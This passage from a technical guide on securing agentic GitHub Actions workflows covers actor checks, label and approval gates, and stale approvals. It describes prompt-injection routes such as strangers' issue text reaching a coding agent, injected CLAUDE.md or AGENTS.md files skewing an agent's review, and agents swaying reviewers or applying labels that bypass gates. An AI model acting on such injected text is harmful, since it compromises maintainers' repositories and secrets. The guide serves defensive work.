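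After Wiz's report, OpenAI introduced the separate list of named bots and stopped trusting Dependabot. Anthropic clarified in its documentation that an allowed bot needs no write access, so maintainers who use claude-code-action still have to judge each bot they list. An unfamiliar name ending in `[bot]` among a workflow's successful runs is a reason to review the list.

### Wildcards, re-runs and the wrong account

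A wildcard is the easiest failure to find because it is written in the workflow file. Setting `allowed_non_write_users` or `allow-users` to `*`, or `roles` to `all`, removes the check on people. The run history then shows successful agent runs triggered by accounts that nobody on the project knows.

RyotaK found that many repositories had inherited the wildcard from Anthropic's published example for sorting issues. Anthropic had marked the setting as risky and suggested it only for workflows with very limited permissions, such as a labeller that can write only to issues. RyotaK objects that even this permission lets an attacker edit an existing issue, which could then reach another agent that trusted the issue's original author. The run also holds a key for the model provider, and at the time it published a summary of the agent's work that anyone could read. Anthropic has since turned the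 summary off by default and made the action ignore issues and comments edited after the trigger.

Automated checks can catch the wildcard before it takes effect. sisaku-security's *AI Action Unrestricted Trigger Rule* flags `allowed_non_write_users: "*"` in workflow files. Anthropic added a workflow to its repository that posts a warning on any pull request that introduces or changes the setting (OctavianGuzu, 2026, *Add non-write users check workflow*). Both checks cover only this setting, so a project that uses codex-action or GitHub Agentic Workflows has to search for the equivalent settings.

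Re-runs cause trouble because the account that started the original run may differ from the one that re-ran it. Since 2022, a re-run has had the privileges of the first account, and GitHub has recorded the second in `triggering_actor`. GitHub's *Differentiating triggering actor from executing actor* (2022) explains that privileges previously came from the person who re-ran the workflow. Suppose a stranger asks FIX for a change and the check rejects the request. A maintainer thinks the failure was a glitch and re-runs the workflow. If the check reads only `triggering_actor`, it now passes, and the agent carries out the stranger's request.

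Checking only `github.actor` has the opposite weakness. The check still reads the name of the maintainer who first started the run, even if someone else restarts it. People need write access to re-run a workflow, which limits the damage, but Apps can also re-run workflows. Anthropic notes that its App can do so if it has write access to Actions. FIX therefore requires write access for both the account that started the run and the one that restarted it. When this problem occurs, the name on GitHub's page for the run differs from the one in the check's log.

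A check on the wrong account can also block legitimate runs. In *pre_activation role check fails for workflow_run events (should use workflow-based trust)*, microsasa reported that workflows started by another workflow never reached the agent in GitHub Agentic Workflows. The role check tested `github-actions[bot]`, which has no role in the repository, and the workflow skipped its work without an error. GitHub Next's reference had listed `workflow_run` among the triggers that skip the role check, but in microsasa's case it ran anyway.

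Such a failure is safe in itself, but it may lead a maintainer to try `roles: all`. It is better to check where the run came from. GitHub's tool now adds conditions that accept a `workflow_run` event only if the earlier run belongs to the same repository and not to a fork. These conditions don't check who started the earlier workflow, so that workflow needs its own actor check if outsiders can trigger it.

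### The text may still come from a stranger

A correct actor check proves only that a permitted account started the run. When a maintainer types `/fix` below a stranger's bug report, the check correctly passes, but the agent still reads the stranger's text.

The text can even arrive after the maintainer has acted. Jha reports a flaw in *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* that let someone with only the triage role add material to a run that a maintainer had properly authorised. The actor check still helps, because an outsider has to wait for a maintainer to start the agent and can't try different wordings at will.

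### What TRIAGE can do

TRIAGE has to accept issues from anyone, so its maintainers should assume that every run reads hostile text. If it uses claude-code-action or codex-action, they have to switch off the action's write-access check. They should do this only in TRIAGE's workflow file and leave the default in place for FIX. RyotaK, who reported around 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system, advises against opening claude-code-action to everyone. A model that only returns text would be enough to choose one of five labels, and using one would avoid running an agent with tools on strangers' issues.

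Moving TRIAGE to a schedule wouldn't solve the problem, because the agent would still read the same strangers' issues, as in Google's scheduled example. The workflow would look stricter, since claude-code-action skips the write-access check on scheduled runs and the maintainers could remove the wildcard. The schedule would only limit how often the agent runs, which helps with cost.

Actor tests can still reduce how often TRIAGE runs. It could refuse bots, so that unknown Apps can't run up the project's costs by opening issues in bulk. It could also skip people who don't need the service. GitHub's example for GitHub Agentic Workflows uses `skip-author-associations` to skip comments from owners, members and collaborators, which need little triage. GitHub also lists `skip-roles` and `skip-bots` settings. A mistake in one of these filters would waste a run or leave an issue unsorted, but it wouldn't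 give a stranger more access.

Maintainers protect themselves mainly by letting a stranger's issue trigger only the choice of a label. Further work, such as reproducing the bug or writing a fix, should wait until a maintainer has read the issue and asked for that work.

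## Using labels that only maintainers can apply

A label gate lets a run proceed only if a trusted person has put a given label on the issue or pull request. For example, a maintainer who has read a stranger's bug report and wants FIX to work on it can add the label to the issue. The gate works because anyone can open an issue in a public repository, but GitHub requires at least the triage role to apply a label, even to one's own issue.

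### From "safe to test" to starting an agent

Projects first used such labels for pull requests from forks, whose code might be malicious. Prow, the Kubernetes project's CI system, uses the label `ok-to-test` for this purpose. GitHub Security Lab treated its "safe to test" label as a sign that someone with write access had vetted the pull request. That inference was sound while repositories had only read, write and admin permissions. In 2019, however, GitHub's *Delegate responsibilities with expanded repository permissions* announced the triage role, which lets people apply labels without write access.

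A label that starts an agent also has to mean something different from "safe to test", which meant that a maintainer had found nothing harmful in the code. For FIX, the label should mean that a maintainer has read the issue and its comments, including any hidden text, and wants the work done.

Wang and colleagues recommend maintainer-applied labels, but few projects seem to use them. Even some of the 56 workflows that had their own effective guard relied on other checks.

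### Label as trigger, label as condition

Since July 2014, GitHub has sent an event whenever someone adds a label (*New assigned/labeled actions for issue and pull request events*, 2014). The event's data contains the added label, the issue or pull request, and the sender, which GitHub's *Webhook events and payloads* defines as the user that triggered the event. The labels already on the item are in a separate list.

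A workflow can start on the `labeled` event and compare `github.event.label.name` with the expected name, so each run needs somebody to add that label. It can also start on another event and check whether the item already has the label. The label then permits runs for as long as it stays on the item, and an outsider may be able to trigger them.

GitHub's *Improper Access Control* gives an example of a flawed version of the second design. The workflow starts whenever someone opens or updates a pull request, and it runs the code if the pull request has the "safe to test" label. An outsider can therefore push new code after the review, and the workflow will run it. FIX would have a similar flaw if any comment on a labelled issue started it, because any stranger could then start it by commenting.

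GitHub's corrected example runs only on the `labeled` event, but it checks all the labels on the item rather than the one just added. If a pull request already has the "safe to test" label, adding `documentation` starts the privileged run again on whatever code the pull request contains by then. GitHub Security Lab's example has the same weakness. Checking that the added label is the approval label fixes both examples.

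GitHub's *LabelOps* compares the two kinds of label trigger in GitHub Agentic Workflows. A `names` filter leaves the label on the item after the run starts, while `label_command` removes it once the workflow is active, so a maintainer can request another run by adding it again. `label_command` suits FIX better because nobody can later mistake a used label for a standing permission.

Standing labels are useful for controlling what an agent reads. In GitHub's integrity filter for the same tool, the `approval-labels` setting lists labels that raise an item to the "approved" level. Labels listed under `refusal-labels` override this. Maintainers need to protect these labels as carefully as a label that starts a run.

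### A label gate for FIX

This version of FIX starts when someone adds the label `~fix`. As before, the example leaves out the job token's permissions.

```yaml
on:
  issues:
    types: [labeled]

jobs:
  fix:
    if: github.event.label.name == '~fix'
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - name: Check who added the label
        env:
          GH_TOKEN: ${{ github.token }}
          SENDER: ${{ github.event.sender.login }}
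          RERUN_BY: ${{ github.triggering_actor }}
        run: |
          for account in "$SENDER" "$RERUN_BY"; do
            level=$(gh api "repos/$GITHUB_REPOSITORY/collaborators/$account/permission" --jq .permission)
            case "$level" in
              admin|write) echo "$account may start FIX" ;;
              *) echo "$account may not start FIX"; exit 1 ;;
            esac
          done
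      - name: Remove the used label
        env:
          GH_TOKEN: ${{ github.token }}
          ISSUE_URL: ${{ github.event.issue.html_url }}
        run: gh issue edit "$ISSUE_URL" --remove-label '~fix'
      # the checkout and agent steps follow here
```

The `if` line checks the label's name, and the first step looks up the permission of the account that added it. If that account lacks the required permission, the label stays on the issue but has no further effect. A maintainer who wants the work done then has to remove the label and add it again.

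According to Sood's *Claude Code Action Bug*, claude-code-action can also start from a label and checks that the actor has write access, but a flaw in version 1.0.185 let triagers add material to the run afterwards.

### Who can really apply a label

Without the permission lookup, FIX would trust everyone and everything that can label an issue. That group is often larger than the maintainers expect.

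People with the triage role can apply labels. Apache's *GitHub roles* says that Apache Software Foundation projects have been able to give this role to committers "and others with a vote link" since September 2020. Such a project may well want its triagers to sort issues but not to start an agent that writes code. Triagers can't create labels, but they can apply the one for FIX because it already exists.

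Issue templates can add labels too. GitHub's *Syntax for issue forms* describes a `labels` field whose entries GitHub adds to every issue created with the template, provided the labels exist in the repository. If a maintainer lists `~fix` there, any stranger who fills in the form also applies the label. The lookup rejects the run because the sender is the stranger, but a workflow that checks only the label's name would start. The solution is to remove the label from the template and have a maintainer add it after reading the issue.

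Many projects also have labelling bots. GitHub's tutorial *Adding labels to issues* shows how to set up a workflow that puts the same label on every new or reopened issue. Other bots choose the label based on the content. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software, uses a workflow to label pull requests according to the files they change, as its *Label gate* explains. An outsider who opens a pull request decides which files to change and can therefore influence the label. Such a label is fine for routing the pull request to the right reviewers, but it shouldn't also start an agent.

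OpenTelemetry's workflow also manages a label called `missing:docs-approval`. Anyone who can remove labels, again including triagers, can clear a gate that waits for such a label to be removed. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, an agent in GitHub Agentic Workflows that is allowed to remove labels can remove any label unless the maintainers list the ones it may remove.

### An agent that labels its way past the gate

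TRIAGE adds labels and FIX starts from one, so TRIAGE could authorise FIX. Suppose TRIAGE's second job applies whatever label the agent returns. A stranger's issue might then lead the agent to return `~fix`, and no maintainer would have asked for the work. Whether FIX starts depends on the credential that TRIAGE uses to add the label:

| Credential that adds the label | Does the label start a run? | Account recorded as the sender | Does FIX's lookup stop the agent? |
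|---|---|---|---|
| Job token | No | `github-actions[bot]` | No run to stop |
| GitHub App token | Yes | The App's bot account | Yes |
| Personal access token | Yes | The person who owns the token | Only if that person lacks write access |

The first row applies to labels on both issues and pull requests, because GitHub's exception for pull requests covers only opening, updating and reopening them. The documentation for GitHub Enterprise Server, the self-hosted edition, lists no exception for pull requests.

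Maintainers shouldn't rely on this rule as their only protection. One of them may later replace TRIAGE's job token with a personal access token so that its labels can start a harmless workflow, such as one that notifies a team. That change would also let TRIAGE start FIX, even though nobody had edited FIX's file.

A label applied with the job token does not start FIX, but it stays on the issue. If FIX checks for the label when someone comments, the stranger can start the run by commenting.

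Dispatch events can also start the workflow without the label. `label_command` automatically adds a `workflow_dispatch` trigger so that maintainers can test the workflow without labelling a real issue, and a job token can use that trigger to start runs. TRIAGE should therefore have no permission to dispatch workflows. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, this means leaving FIX out of the `dispatch-workflow` output, which lets an agent request runs of other workflows.

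The most direct fix is to have TRIAGE's second job accept only its five labels. Apache's *Issue Triage Agent* similarly limits its agent to seven labels. Maintainers still have to check that none of the allowed labels starts a workflow. In one of GitHub's examples, an agent starts when someone adds `bug`, `critical` or `security`. If TRIAGE used an App token in that repository, adding `bug` to an issue would start that agent.

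Reserved names make this easier to check. GitHub's documentation for Agentic Workflows suggests starting the names of trigger labels with `~` and putting the pattern `~*` in the `blocked` setting for the agent's labels. The tool tests `blocked` before `allowed`, so a blocked label stays blocked even if someone also allows it by mistake. This helps in a repository with hundreds of labels, where a full list of permitted labels would be hard to maintain. The naming convention fails if a maintainer forgets the prefix when creating a trigger label.

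FIX's sender check protects against labels from any workflow, including ones that the project adds later. It can't detect an agent that uses a maintainer's personal access token, because GitHub records the maintainer as the sender. TRIAGE should therefore use the job token and the fixed list, and FIX should keep its check in case another workflow uses neither. Wang and colleagues' analysis would probably count a label gate as effective even if a separate workflow could apply the label, because it examines each workflow largely on its own.

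### Labels, comment commands and assignment

A maintainer could also start FIX with a comment, as in the earlier version, or by assigning the issue to the agent's account. Labels, comments and assignments all need a check of the sender. Anyone can type a command in a comment, so OpenWrt's review workflow depends entirely on its author check to keep strangers out. Adding a label or assigning an issue requires the triage role, so a missing or faulty check would let in triagers and bots, but not just anyone, unless a template applies the label.

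According to GitHub's *Command Triggers*, a command in GitHub Agentic Workflows works in the body of an issue as well as in a comment, and editing the text can trigger it. If a stranger's issue began with the command, a maintainer who corrected a typo in it could start the agent by accident. Limiting the command to new comments avoids this.

Labels appear in the list of issues, so a maintainer can find every issue waiting for FIX without reading the comments on each one. GitHub's issue events API also shows who added a label, even after the label is removed. Comments are a weaker record of who approved what, because their authors can edit or delete them.

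Even a triager can remove a label, but removing it doesn't stop a run that has already started. Only someone with write access can cancel the run. To stop everybody from applying the label, a maintainer can delete it from the repository, because recreating it requires write access. GitHub Agentic Workflows rejects labels that don't exist unless the maintainers turn on `create-if-missing`, so they should leave that setting off.

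A label's main weakness is that it doesn't record why the maintainer applied it. `~fix` looks the same whether the maintainer read the whole discussion or clicked the wrong entry in a menu. A comment can explain the decision and narrow the task, for instance by limiting the change to one function. Some triage agents have to explain their labels. Apache's agent posts a comment with its reasons, and GitHub Agentic Workflows lets an agent attach a rationale and a confidence level. Maintainers could likewise leave a short comment before adding the label.

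Assignment shows who should do the work, but not which of several possible tasks an agent should perform. It also shares some of the gaps of labels. Templates can assign people automatically, and GitHub Agentic Workflows has an output that lets one agent assign an issue to Copilot's coding agent. Maintainers who use assignment as a gate should leave that output off in workflows that read strangers' text.

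For FIX, a label works well if the request is always the same, and a comment is better if maintainers usually need to say what they want changed. GitHub Agentic Workflows can accept both in one workflow, but either one then starts the run, so the comment needs as strict a check as the label.

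## Requiring a person's approval before a run starts or its changes count

An approval gate holds a pending run or change until a named person or group approves it. This differs from the `~fix` label, which a maintainer adds to request a run. GitHub offers approval gates at several points between an outsider's first action and a published release.

| Approval point | Who can consent | What waits for consent |
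|---|---|---|
| Before a run on a fork's pull request | Anyone with write access | The outsider's code, which would run on the project's runners |
| Before a job that uses an environment | Any one of the listed reviewers | The job and the environment's secrets |
| Before workflows run on an agent's pull request | Anyone with write access | The agent's code, which would run with the repository's credentials |
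| Before a merge | Reviewers with write access, and code owners if the rules require them | The change to the protected branch |
| Before a release | Any one of the release environment's reviewers | The publishing credentials |

Requiring approval before a run starts can keep hostile text from reaching the agent, but the approver has to decide without seeing any results. Requiring it after the run holds back the agent's changes until the approver has read them, but by then the agent may already have leaked a credential.

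### Runs from forks

When an outsider opens a pull request from a fork, GitHub may hold the resulting runs until someone with write access approves them. GitHub (2021) introduced this gate in April 2021 for first-time contributors. Organisations can now choose between three levels, which GitHub describes in its settings guide:

- First-time contributors who are new to GitHub: approval is necessary only for people with new accounts who have never had a commit merged into the repository.
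- First-time contributors: approval is necessary for anyone who has never had a commit merged. This is the default.
- All external contributors: approval is necessary for everyone except the repository's members and owners and the organisation's members.

GitHub checks both the author of the pull request and the account that caused the event. On the first two levels, the requirement ends once the project has merged anything by that person. GitHub warns that a malicious user could meet this condition with a typo fix, even one merged as part of somebody else's pull request. A project that wants to review every outsider's code before running it therefore needs the strictest level.

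This gate does little for most agentic workflows. It covers `pull_request` and two related review events, but not `pull_request_target`, issues or ordinary comments. TRIAGE and FIX both start from issues, so changing the level would not affect either.

The gate matters more if the project uses its own machines as runners, because the contributor's code executes on them once a maintainer approves the run or the contributor no longer needs approval. It also matters in private repositories, where administrators can choose to send write tokens and secrets to runs from forks. An agent could then use a model key to review a fork's pull request, but the contributor's code would have access to the same secrets. Administrators who send secrets to these runs should also turn on the separate setting that requires approval for contributors without write access.

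To approve a run, a maintainer opens the list of changed files, inspects the changes and clicks a button, according to GitHub's *Approving workflow runs from forks*. GitHub deletes runs that have waited more than 30 days for approval. Two weeks after introducing the approval requirement, GitHub (2021) released an API for approving runs, so an approved run doesn't prove that a person looked at the code. An agent's credentials shouldn't allow it to use that API.

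### Environments with required reviewers

An environment is a named set of secrets and rules in the repository's settings. A job that names an environment in the workflow file must satisfy that environment's rules before it starts. If the rules list required reviewers, the job waits until one of them approves it, and only then can it read the environment's secrets.

Required reviews protect only the secrets that maintainers store in the environment. If maintainers also keep a copy of one among the repository's ordinary secrets, another job can use it without anyone's approval. GitHub notes that required reviews don't isolate the runner, so a project that uses its own machines has to protect them separately.

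According to GitHub's reference on environments, maintainers can list up to six people or teams as reviewers, and any one of them can approve the job. A longer list therefore makes approval easier to get. Reviewers need only read access to the repository, so a careless list could let people who aren't allowed to push code approve the job. For a job that runs an agent, it makes sense to list a team whose members all have write access.

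According to GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*, the reviewer opens the waiting run, clicks "Review deployments", selects the environment, and approves or rejects the job, with an optional comment. If the reviewer rejects it, the workflow fails.

By default, a reviewer may approve a run that they started. Since October 2023, administrators have been able to turn on a setting that prevents this, according to GitHub's *Actions* (2023). If FIX's job used an environment with this setting, the maintainer who added the label would need a colleague to approve the run.

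Administrators can also skip the gate while a job is pending by clicking "Start all waiting jobs" and entering a reason. Another environment setting removes this option. A project that wants two people to agree to every run has to change both settings.

Whether required reviewers are available depends on the plan:

| Repository and plan | Environments and their secrets | Required reviewers |
|---|---|---|
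| Public, any current plan | Yes | Yes |
| Private, Free | No | No |
| Private, Pro or Team | Yes | No |
| Private, Enterprise | Yes | Yes |

The third row is easy to misread because the workflow file contains only the environment's name. If a company copies a workflow from a public repository into a private one on the Team plan, the line that names the environment still works, but the job no longer pauses for approval. The file doesn't show this change, so an auditor has to check the repository's settings.

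An environment can also limit which branches may use it. In December 2025 GitHub changed how it applies these rules to pull request events, to reduce the cases where code from a user-controlled branch could run with environment secrets. Projects that set up their rules before then should retest them.

### Review before merge

FIX's pull request doesn't change the main branch until somebody merges it, and a branch rule can require one or more approving reviews before the merge. The reviewer sees the finished change, which makes review the most useful gate for an agent that writes code.

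A general requirement for one approval treats a corrected comment and a new release script alike. Code owners make it more specific. A file called `CODEOWNERS` assigns paths to people or teams, and a branch rule can then require the owner's approval for any pull request that changes those paths. A project that uses agents could start with these entries:

```
/.github/    @example/maintainers
CLAUDE.md    @example/maintainers
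AGENTS.md    @example/maintainers
GEMINI.md    @example/maintainers
```

The first line covers the workflow files, and also the `CODEOWNERS` file itself if the project keeps it in that directory. The other lines cover files that agents load standing instructions from. Build scripts and release configuration belong on the list too, since they later run with credentials. The team needs write access. The rule requiring code owners' reviews also has to be on, because otherwise GitHub requests their review but doesn't require it.

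Someone can also bypass a review by dismissing it. The newsletter Main Branch reports that anyone with write access used to be able to dismiss a review that blocked a merge. Rulesets, GitHub's newer form of branch rules, now let administrators name the users, teams or Apps that may do so. That list should leave out any App whose credentials an agent can use. GitHub also offers rules that withdraw an approval when the code changes and that require approval of the latest version from someone other than the person who pushed it.

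FIX needs one more setting to open its pull request. In a new organisation, workflows can't use the job token to create or approve pull requests, and a single GitHub setting controls both. Turning it on for FIX also lets other workflows in the repository submit approvals. The hurried version of TRIAGE has a token that can write to pull requests, so a stranger's issue could influence an agent that can approve a stranger's code. TRIAGE doesn't need that permission, and the maintainers should remove it before they change the setting. Requiring a code owner's approval adds some protection, because a workflow's approval doesn't satisfy that rule.

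### Approval before release

A merged change still has to reach users. If a workflow publishes the package, the maintainers can put the publishing job behind an environment and store the registry's password there:

```yaml
jobs:
  publish:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    environment: release
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v6
      - name: Publish the package
        env:
          REGISTRY_TOKEN: ${{ secrets.REGISTRY_TOKEN }}
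        run: ./scripts/publish.sh
```

The `environment` line makes the job wait for approval if the `release` environment has required reviewers. No agent should run in this job or in any other job that uses this environment. Releases are much less frequent than agent runs, so requiring a second person to approve them is a small burden.

An approver can stop a release that nobody planned, but is less likely to notice something unexpected in a planned one. In the Clinejection case, the harm came through the contents of a build cache, which don't appear in any list of changed files.

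### GitHub's own coding agent

GitHub sells a coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, that does roughly the same work as FIX. A user assigns it an issue, and it writes code on its own branch and opens a draft pull request. By default, only people with write access can start it. GitHub doesn't let the agent mark its pull request as ready for review, approve it or merge it, so a person has to take these steps.

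By default, GitHub Actions workflows don't start automatically on pull requests from Copilot coding agent. Someone with write access has to read the changes and click "Approve and run workflows". GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) compares the agent to an outside contributor to an open-source project. However, the agent's branch is in the base repository, so the limits on forks don't apply. Without this approval, a changed build script could run with the repository's secrets before anyone had read it.

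Waiting for approval also delays the test results, and since March 2026 administrators have been able to turn the requirement off. GitHub warns that unreviewed code could then gain write access to the repository or obtain its secrets. The setting applies to the whole repository, so turning it off is reasonable only if every workflow that a pull request can start would be safe even if the pull request contained hostile code.

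As of September 2026, GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* states that if someone asks Copilot for a change, their own approval of the pull request doesn't count towards the required number, and another reviewer has to approve it. The requester can still click the approval button, and can start the workflows if they have write access. The rule has no effect in a repository that requires no approvals, where the requester can merge the change themselves. If a maintainer works alone and the repository requires an approval, nobody can approve the changes they request from Copilot.

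GitHub extends the same rule to automations, which start the agent on a schedule or in response to an event. It treats the person who created the automation as the author of its pull requests, so that person can't approve them. By default, automations ignore events from people without write access. Workflows on an automation's pull requests also need approval before they run, which keeps the automation from setting off a chain of workflows.

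FIX doesn't get all of these protections, because GitHub sees only the account that opened the pull request. The credential that FIX uses therefore makes a difference:

| What opens the pull request | Do workflows on it wait for approval? | Whose approval doesn't count? |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot cloud agent | Yes, unless an administrator turned this off | The person who asked for the change |
| FIX with the job token | Yes | No maintainer's |
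| FIX with a GitHub App token | No | No maintainer's |
| FIX with a personal access token | No | The token owner's |

The second row describes a recent improvement. Until June 2026, pull requests opened with the job token couldn't run CI workflows, and projects sometimes merged them untested by accident, according to GitHub's *Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved* (2026). Many maintainers probably used an App token or a personal access token instead. They can now go back to the job token, which lets them approve the run before the agent's code executes.

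The last column shows a gap in FIX. A maintainer can add the label and later approve the resulting pull request, because its author is `github-actions[bot]` and GitHub doesn't connect the request with the approval. If the branch requires only one approval, a single person can request, approve and merge the change. Requiring two approvals closes the gap, since at least one must come from somebody else. Requiring approval from someone other than the last pusher doesn't help, because the last pusher is the bot.

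### When the approver is also an agent

A required approval may no longer come from a person. Copilot code review, a separate GitHub product that comments on pull requests, normally leaves reviews that don't count towards the required number of approvals. In a public preview announced in September 2026, administrators can let it submit approvals that do count. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), this is off by default, and a repository can limit it to certain file paths.

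A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had announced that Copilot code review could automatically review pull requests by bots, including Copilot cloud agent. Neither announcement rules out using the two features together, so an agent's approval might count towards the approval requirement for code written by an agent. A person would still have to merge the pull request, but might do so without reading it if the page shows it as approved.

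*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) ran attacks against agents from four providers in real GitHub workflows. In some of them, a file in the pull request changed the agent's judgement so that its review missed a malicious change. The paper didn't test Copilot, so Copilot's resistance to such attacks is unknown. Caution still seems warranted, because a reviewing agent reads material that the author of the pull request controls, just as the agent that wrote the code may have read a stranger's issue.

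To save reviewers' time, a project could use the path setting to let Copilot approve changes to documentation, and leave code, workflow files and agents' instructions to people. However, some documentation files also contain instructions for agents. A rule that accepts every Markdown file would let Copilot approve changes to `AGENTS.md`.

### What the approver sees

An approval gate relies on the maintainer's judgment, which depends partly on what the approval page shows. For a fork, the page helpfully leads the maintainer to the changed files. GitHub advises special care with changes in `.github/workflows/`.

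An approver who looks mainly for changed workflows could miss an attack on a workflow that runs an agent. The most serious attacks in *GitInject* used a configuration file such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`. The outsider added the file to a pull request, and the agent loaded it as instructions from its operator before it began the review. Agents' configuration files therefore need the same attention as workflow files.

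Reviewing a job for an environment is harder. GitHub's instructions take the reviewer to a list of environments and a comment box, but don't include a step for reading an issue or code. If FIX used an environment, a reviewer might approve it knowing little more than the workflow's name. An earlier job without secrets could put a link to the issue in the run's summary so the reviewer can open the request. Even then, the issue may contain text that is invisible in a browser.

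At the merge, the reviewer sees the code and a description that the agent probably wrote. Even an accurate description may omit why the agent made an unusual change. Copilot's commit messages link to a log of the agent's session, and GitHub names the person who requested the work as a co-author. FIX could similarly link to the issue and the run in its pull request. A reviewer who finds an unexplained change to a build script could then use those links to look for the reason.

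### Load, habit and persuasion

Agents increase the number of changes people have to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and reports pull requests at 2.09 times the baseline. If total review time stays the same, each pull request gets slightly less than half as much. The figure doesn't show how many more mistakes reviewers miss, and some of the additional pull requests may be small.

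Approvers probably also get used to saying yes. A maintainer who has approved a hundred harmless runs has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too, and clicking takes much less effort than reading the files. Careless approvals are hard to detect because they leave the same record as careful ones, though the time between opening the page and approving can give a rough indication. If a gate has produced no rejections in a year, the maintainers should ask whether anyone still reads what it holds back, and whether they need the gate.

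An agent can also argue for its own code. It writes the description and may answer the reviewer's questions, so an outsider who has influenced the agent may indirectly influence those answers. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, reported in August 2026, a maintainer refused the code. One refusal shows that a person can resist such persuasion, but not how often people do, particularly when they have many other pull requests to review. Maintainers can reduce this risk by judging the code before they read the agent's explanation, and by asking a colleague rather than the agent about anything they don't understand.

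### Where to place the gates

People who build agentic workflows disagree about how much to rely on approval. The *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), from GitHub's Agentic Workflows team, lists manual approval as an inadequate traditional strategy because it creates bottlenecks, "defeating automation's purpose". Instead, a separate job checks and carries out what the agent proposes. The specification still includes a preview mode in which a person can inspect the proposed operations before any take effect.

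Isbarov and colleagues studied workflows that start without approval. They note that requiring approval could prevent every attack they tested, but only if the maintainer withholds it. An approval gate therefore gives someone a chance to refuse an agent's run, but an approved run is no safer than it would be without the gate, and the contributor has to wait for the decision.

Both objections are weaker when approvals are rare and the approver can read the actual change. Maintainers should therefore use automatic checks wherever a rule can decide, such as an actor check to block strangers' commands, and ask for a person's approval only for the few decisions that need it.

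For FIX, the maintainer's label already approves the run, so a public project usually doesn't need an environment on the agent's job as well. An environment is worth adding if that job needs a valuable secret, such as a password for a private registry. It should then prevent people from approving their own runs, since a second approval from the same maintainer adds almost nothing.

An environment would cause a problem for the comment-triggered version of FIX. The whole job waits for approval, including its first step, which checks the commenter's permissions, so any stranger could send reviewers an approval request by typing `/fix`. Checking the comment author's association in the job's `if` condition would prevent most of these requests. The permission lookup should stay in the job because it is the stricter test.

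After the agent finishes, FIX should open its pull request with the job token, so that the project's workflows wait until a maintainer has read the changes. This gate can't protect the credentials in FIX's own job, because the agent has already run the tests there, so the maintainers have to limit those credentials separately.

The branch should require two approvals before a merge, or one if the team accepts that the person who asked for a fix may also approve it. Code owners should review changes to workflows, build scripts and agents' instructions. The release job should have its own environment, whose reviewers approve each release rather than each fix. For an ordinary fix, people then decide whether to request the work, whether to run the project's workflows on it and whether to merge it. If that is too slow, the team should reconsider the approval to run workflows, but only after removing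 secrets and write access from every workflow that the pull request can start.

TRIAGE should not need an approval gate as long as it can only add one of its five labels and none of those labels starts another workflow. The worst result is then a wrong label, which anyone with the triage role can correct in seconds. A maintainer would have to read the issue to approve a run sensibly, and by then they could have chosen the label themselves. The hurried version of TRIAGE has enough access to do harm, but removing that access is better than asking someone to approve every new issue.

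## Making sure the agent reads what was approved

When a maintainer adds a label, types a command or approves a job, they are approving the content they have just read. The agent reads it later, and may get a newer version or extra text that the maintainer never saw. An actor check can't detect this, because an authorized person did give approval. The workflow also has to control which version of the content reaches the agent.

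### Code that changes after the label

Suppose a project has an agent review pull requests from forks after a maintainer adds the label `~review`. The contributor can keep pushing commits, so the label may still be there after the code the maintainer read has changed. The label is then a stale approval, which was given for one version of the content but is applied to a later one.

The faulty "safe to test" workflow described earlier has this problem. It comes from GitHub's documentation of a rule in CodeQL, its tool for finding flaws in code. The workflow also fetches the code by the name of the outsider's branch, which always points to the newest commit. A commit hash always identifies the same version because Git computes it from the commit itself.

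The timeline below shows both errors. It assumes a workflow that starts when someone adds the label and again on every new commit.

| Time | What happens | Fetched by branch name | Fetched by the hash in the event's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | An outsider opens a pull request with commit A | | |
| 10:20 | A maintainer reads A and adds the label, which starts a run | | |
| 10:21 | The outsider pushes commit B | | |
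| 10:22 | The run from 10:20 reaches its checkout step | B | A |
| 11:30 | The outsider pushes commit C, which starts another run | C | C |

At 10:22, fetching the commit by its hash ensures that the run uses the code the maintainer read. At 11:30, it doesn't help, because the new event contains the hash of commit C. GitHub's corrected example therefore starts only when someone adds a label, and it fetches the commit by its hash.

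A second CodeQL rule covers code that changes between the check and the checkout. GitHub applies it to environments as well as labels, and recommends checking out the commit hash in both cases. CodeQL rates this flaw's severity at 7.5, compared with 9.3 for the flaw in the first rule. The difference seems reasonable, since an outsider has only a short time to change the code before one checkout but can use a standing label repeatedly.

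The hash can also cause the opposite mismatch when a job uses an environment. The job may wait hours for a reviewer, and the hash in its event data still identifies the commit that started the run, while the pull request's page shows the newest commits. A reviewer who reads only that page may approve a run on older code that they have never seen. An earlier job without secrets can avoid this by putting a link to the exact commit in the run's summary.

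### Approvals that name the version

Using a hash from the event's data leaves one small gap. If the outsider pushes a commit after the maintainer opens the page but before the maintainer adds the label, the event contains the new commit. The maintainer then approves something they haven't read, even though the workflow handled the event correctly.

*Split-Second Side Doors* (Proulx, 2025) recommends that the maintainer put the commit's hash in the approving comment. The workflow then uses that commit or stops. This matters most where a bot copies approved commits from a fork into the base repository, because the code then runs with more permissions than it had in the fork.

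Typing hashes is tedious, so Proulx also suggests starting the workflow from a submitted review, using the `pull_request_review` event. The event's data contains both the maintainer's text and the hash of the commit under review. The workflow still has to check the reviewer's permission, since anyone with read access can submit a review.

Some projects instead compare the time of the last push with the time of the maintainer's comment. A workflow in the Jupyter Notebook project was meant to stop if the outsider had pushed code after the comment. Its script read the push time from a field that didn't exist, so the conversion to a date failed and the workflow continued without making the comparison. The researcher who reported the original problem had checked this fix and missed the error. Jupyter disabled the workflow in November 2025. A script that can't determine the time of the last push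 should end the run.

It also helps to remove the label when the code changes, mainly because a colleague who sees `~review` on a pull request will probably assume that it applies to the current code. Removing the label can't replace the hash, because the automated job that does it takes a few seconds to start. After the label is removed, the maintainer has to read the new commits and add it again, which is less work if they compare the new version with the one they last approved.

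### GitHub's block on checking out fork code

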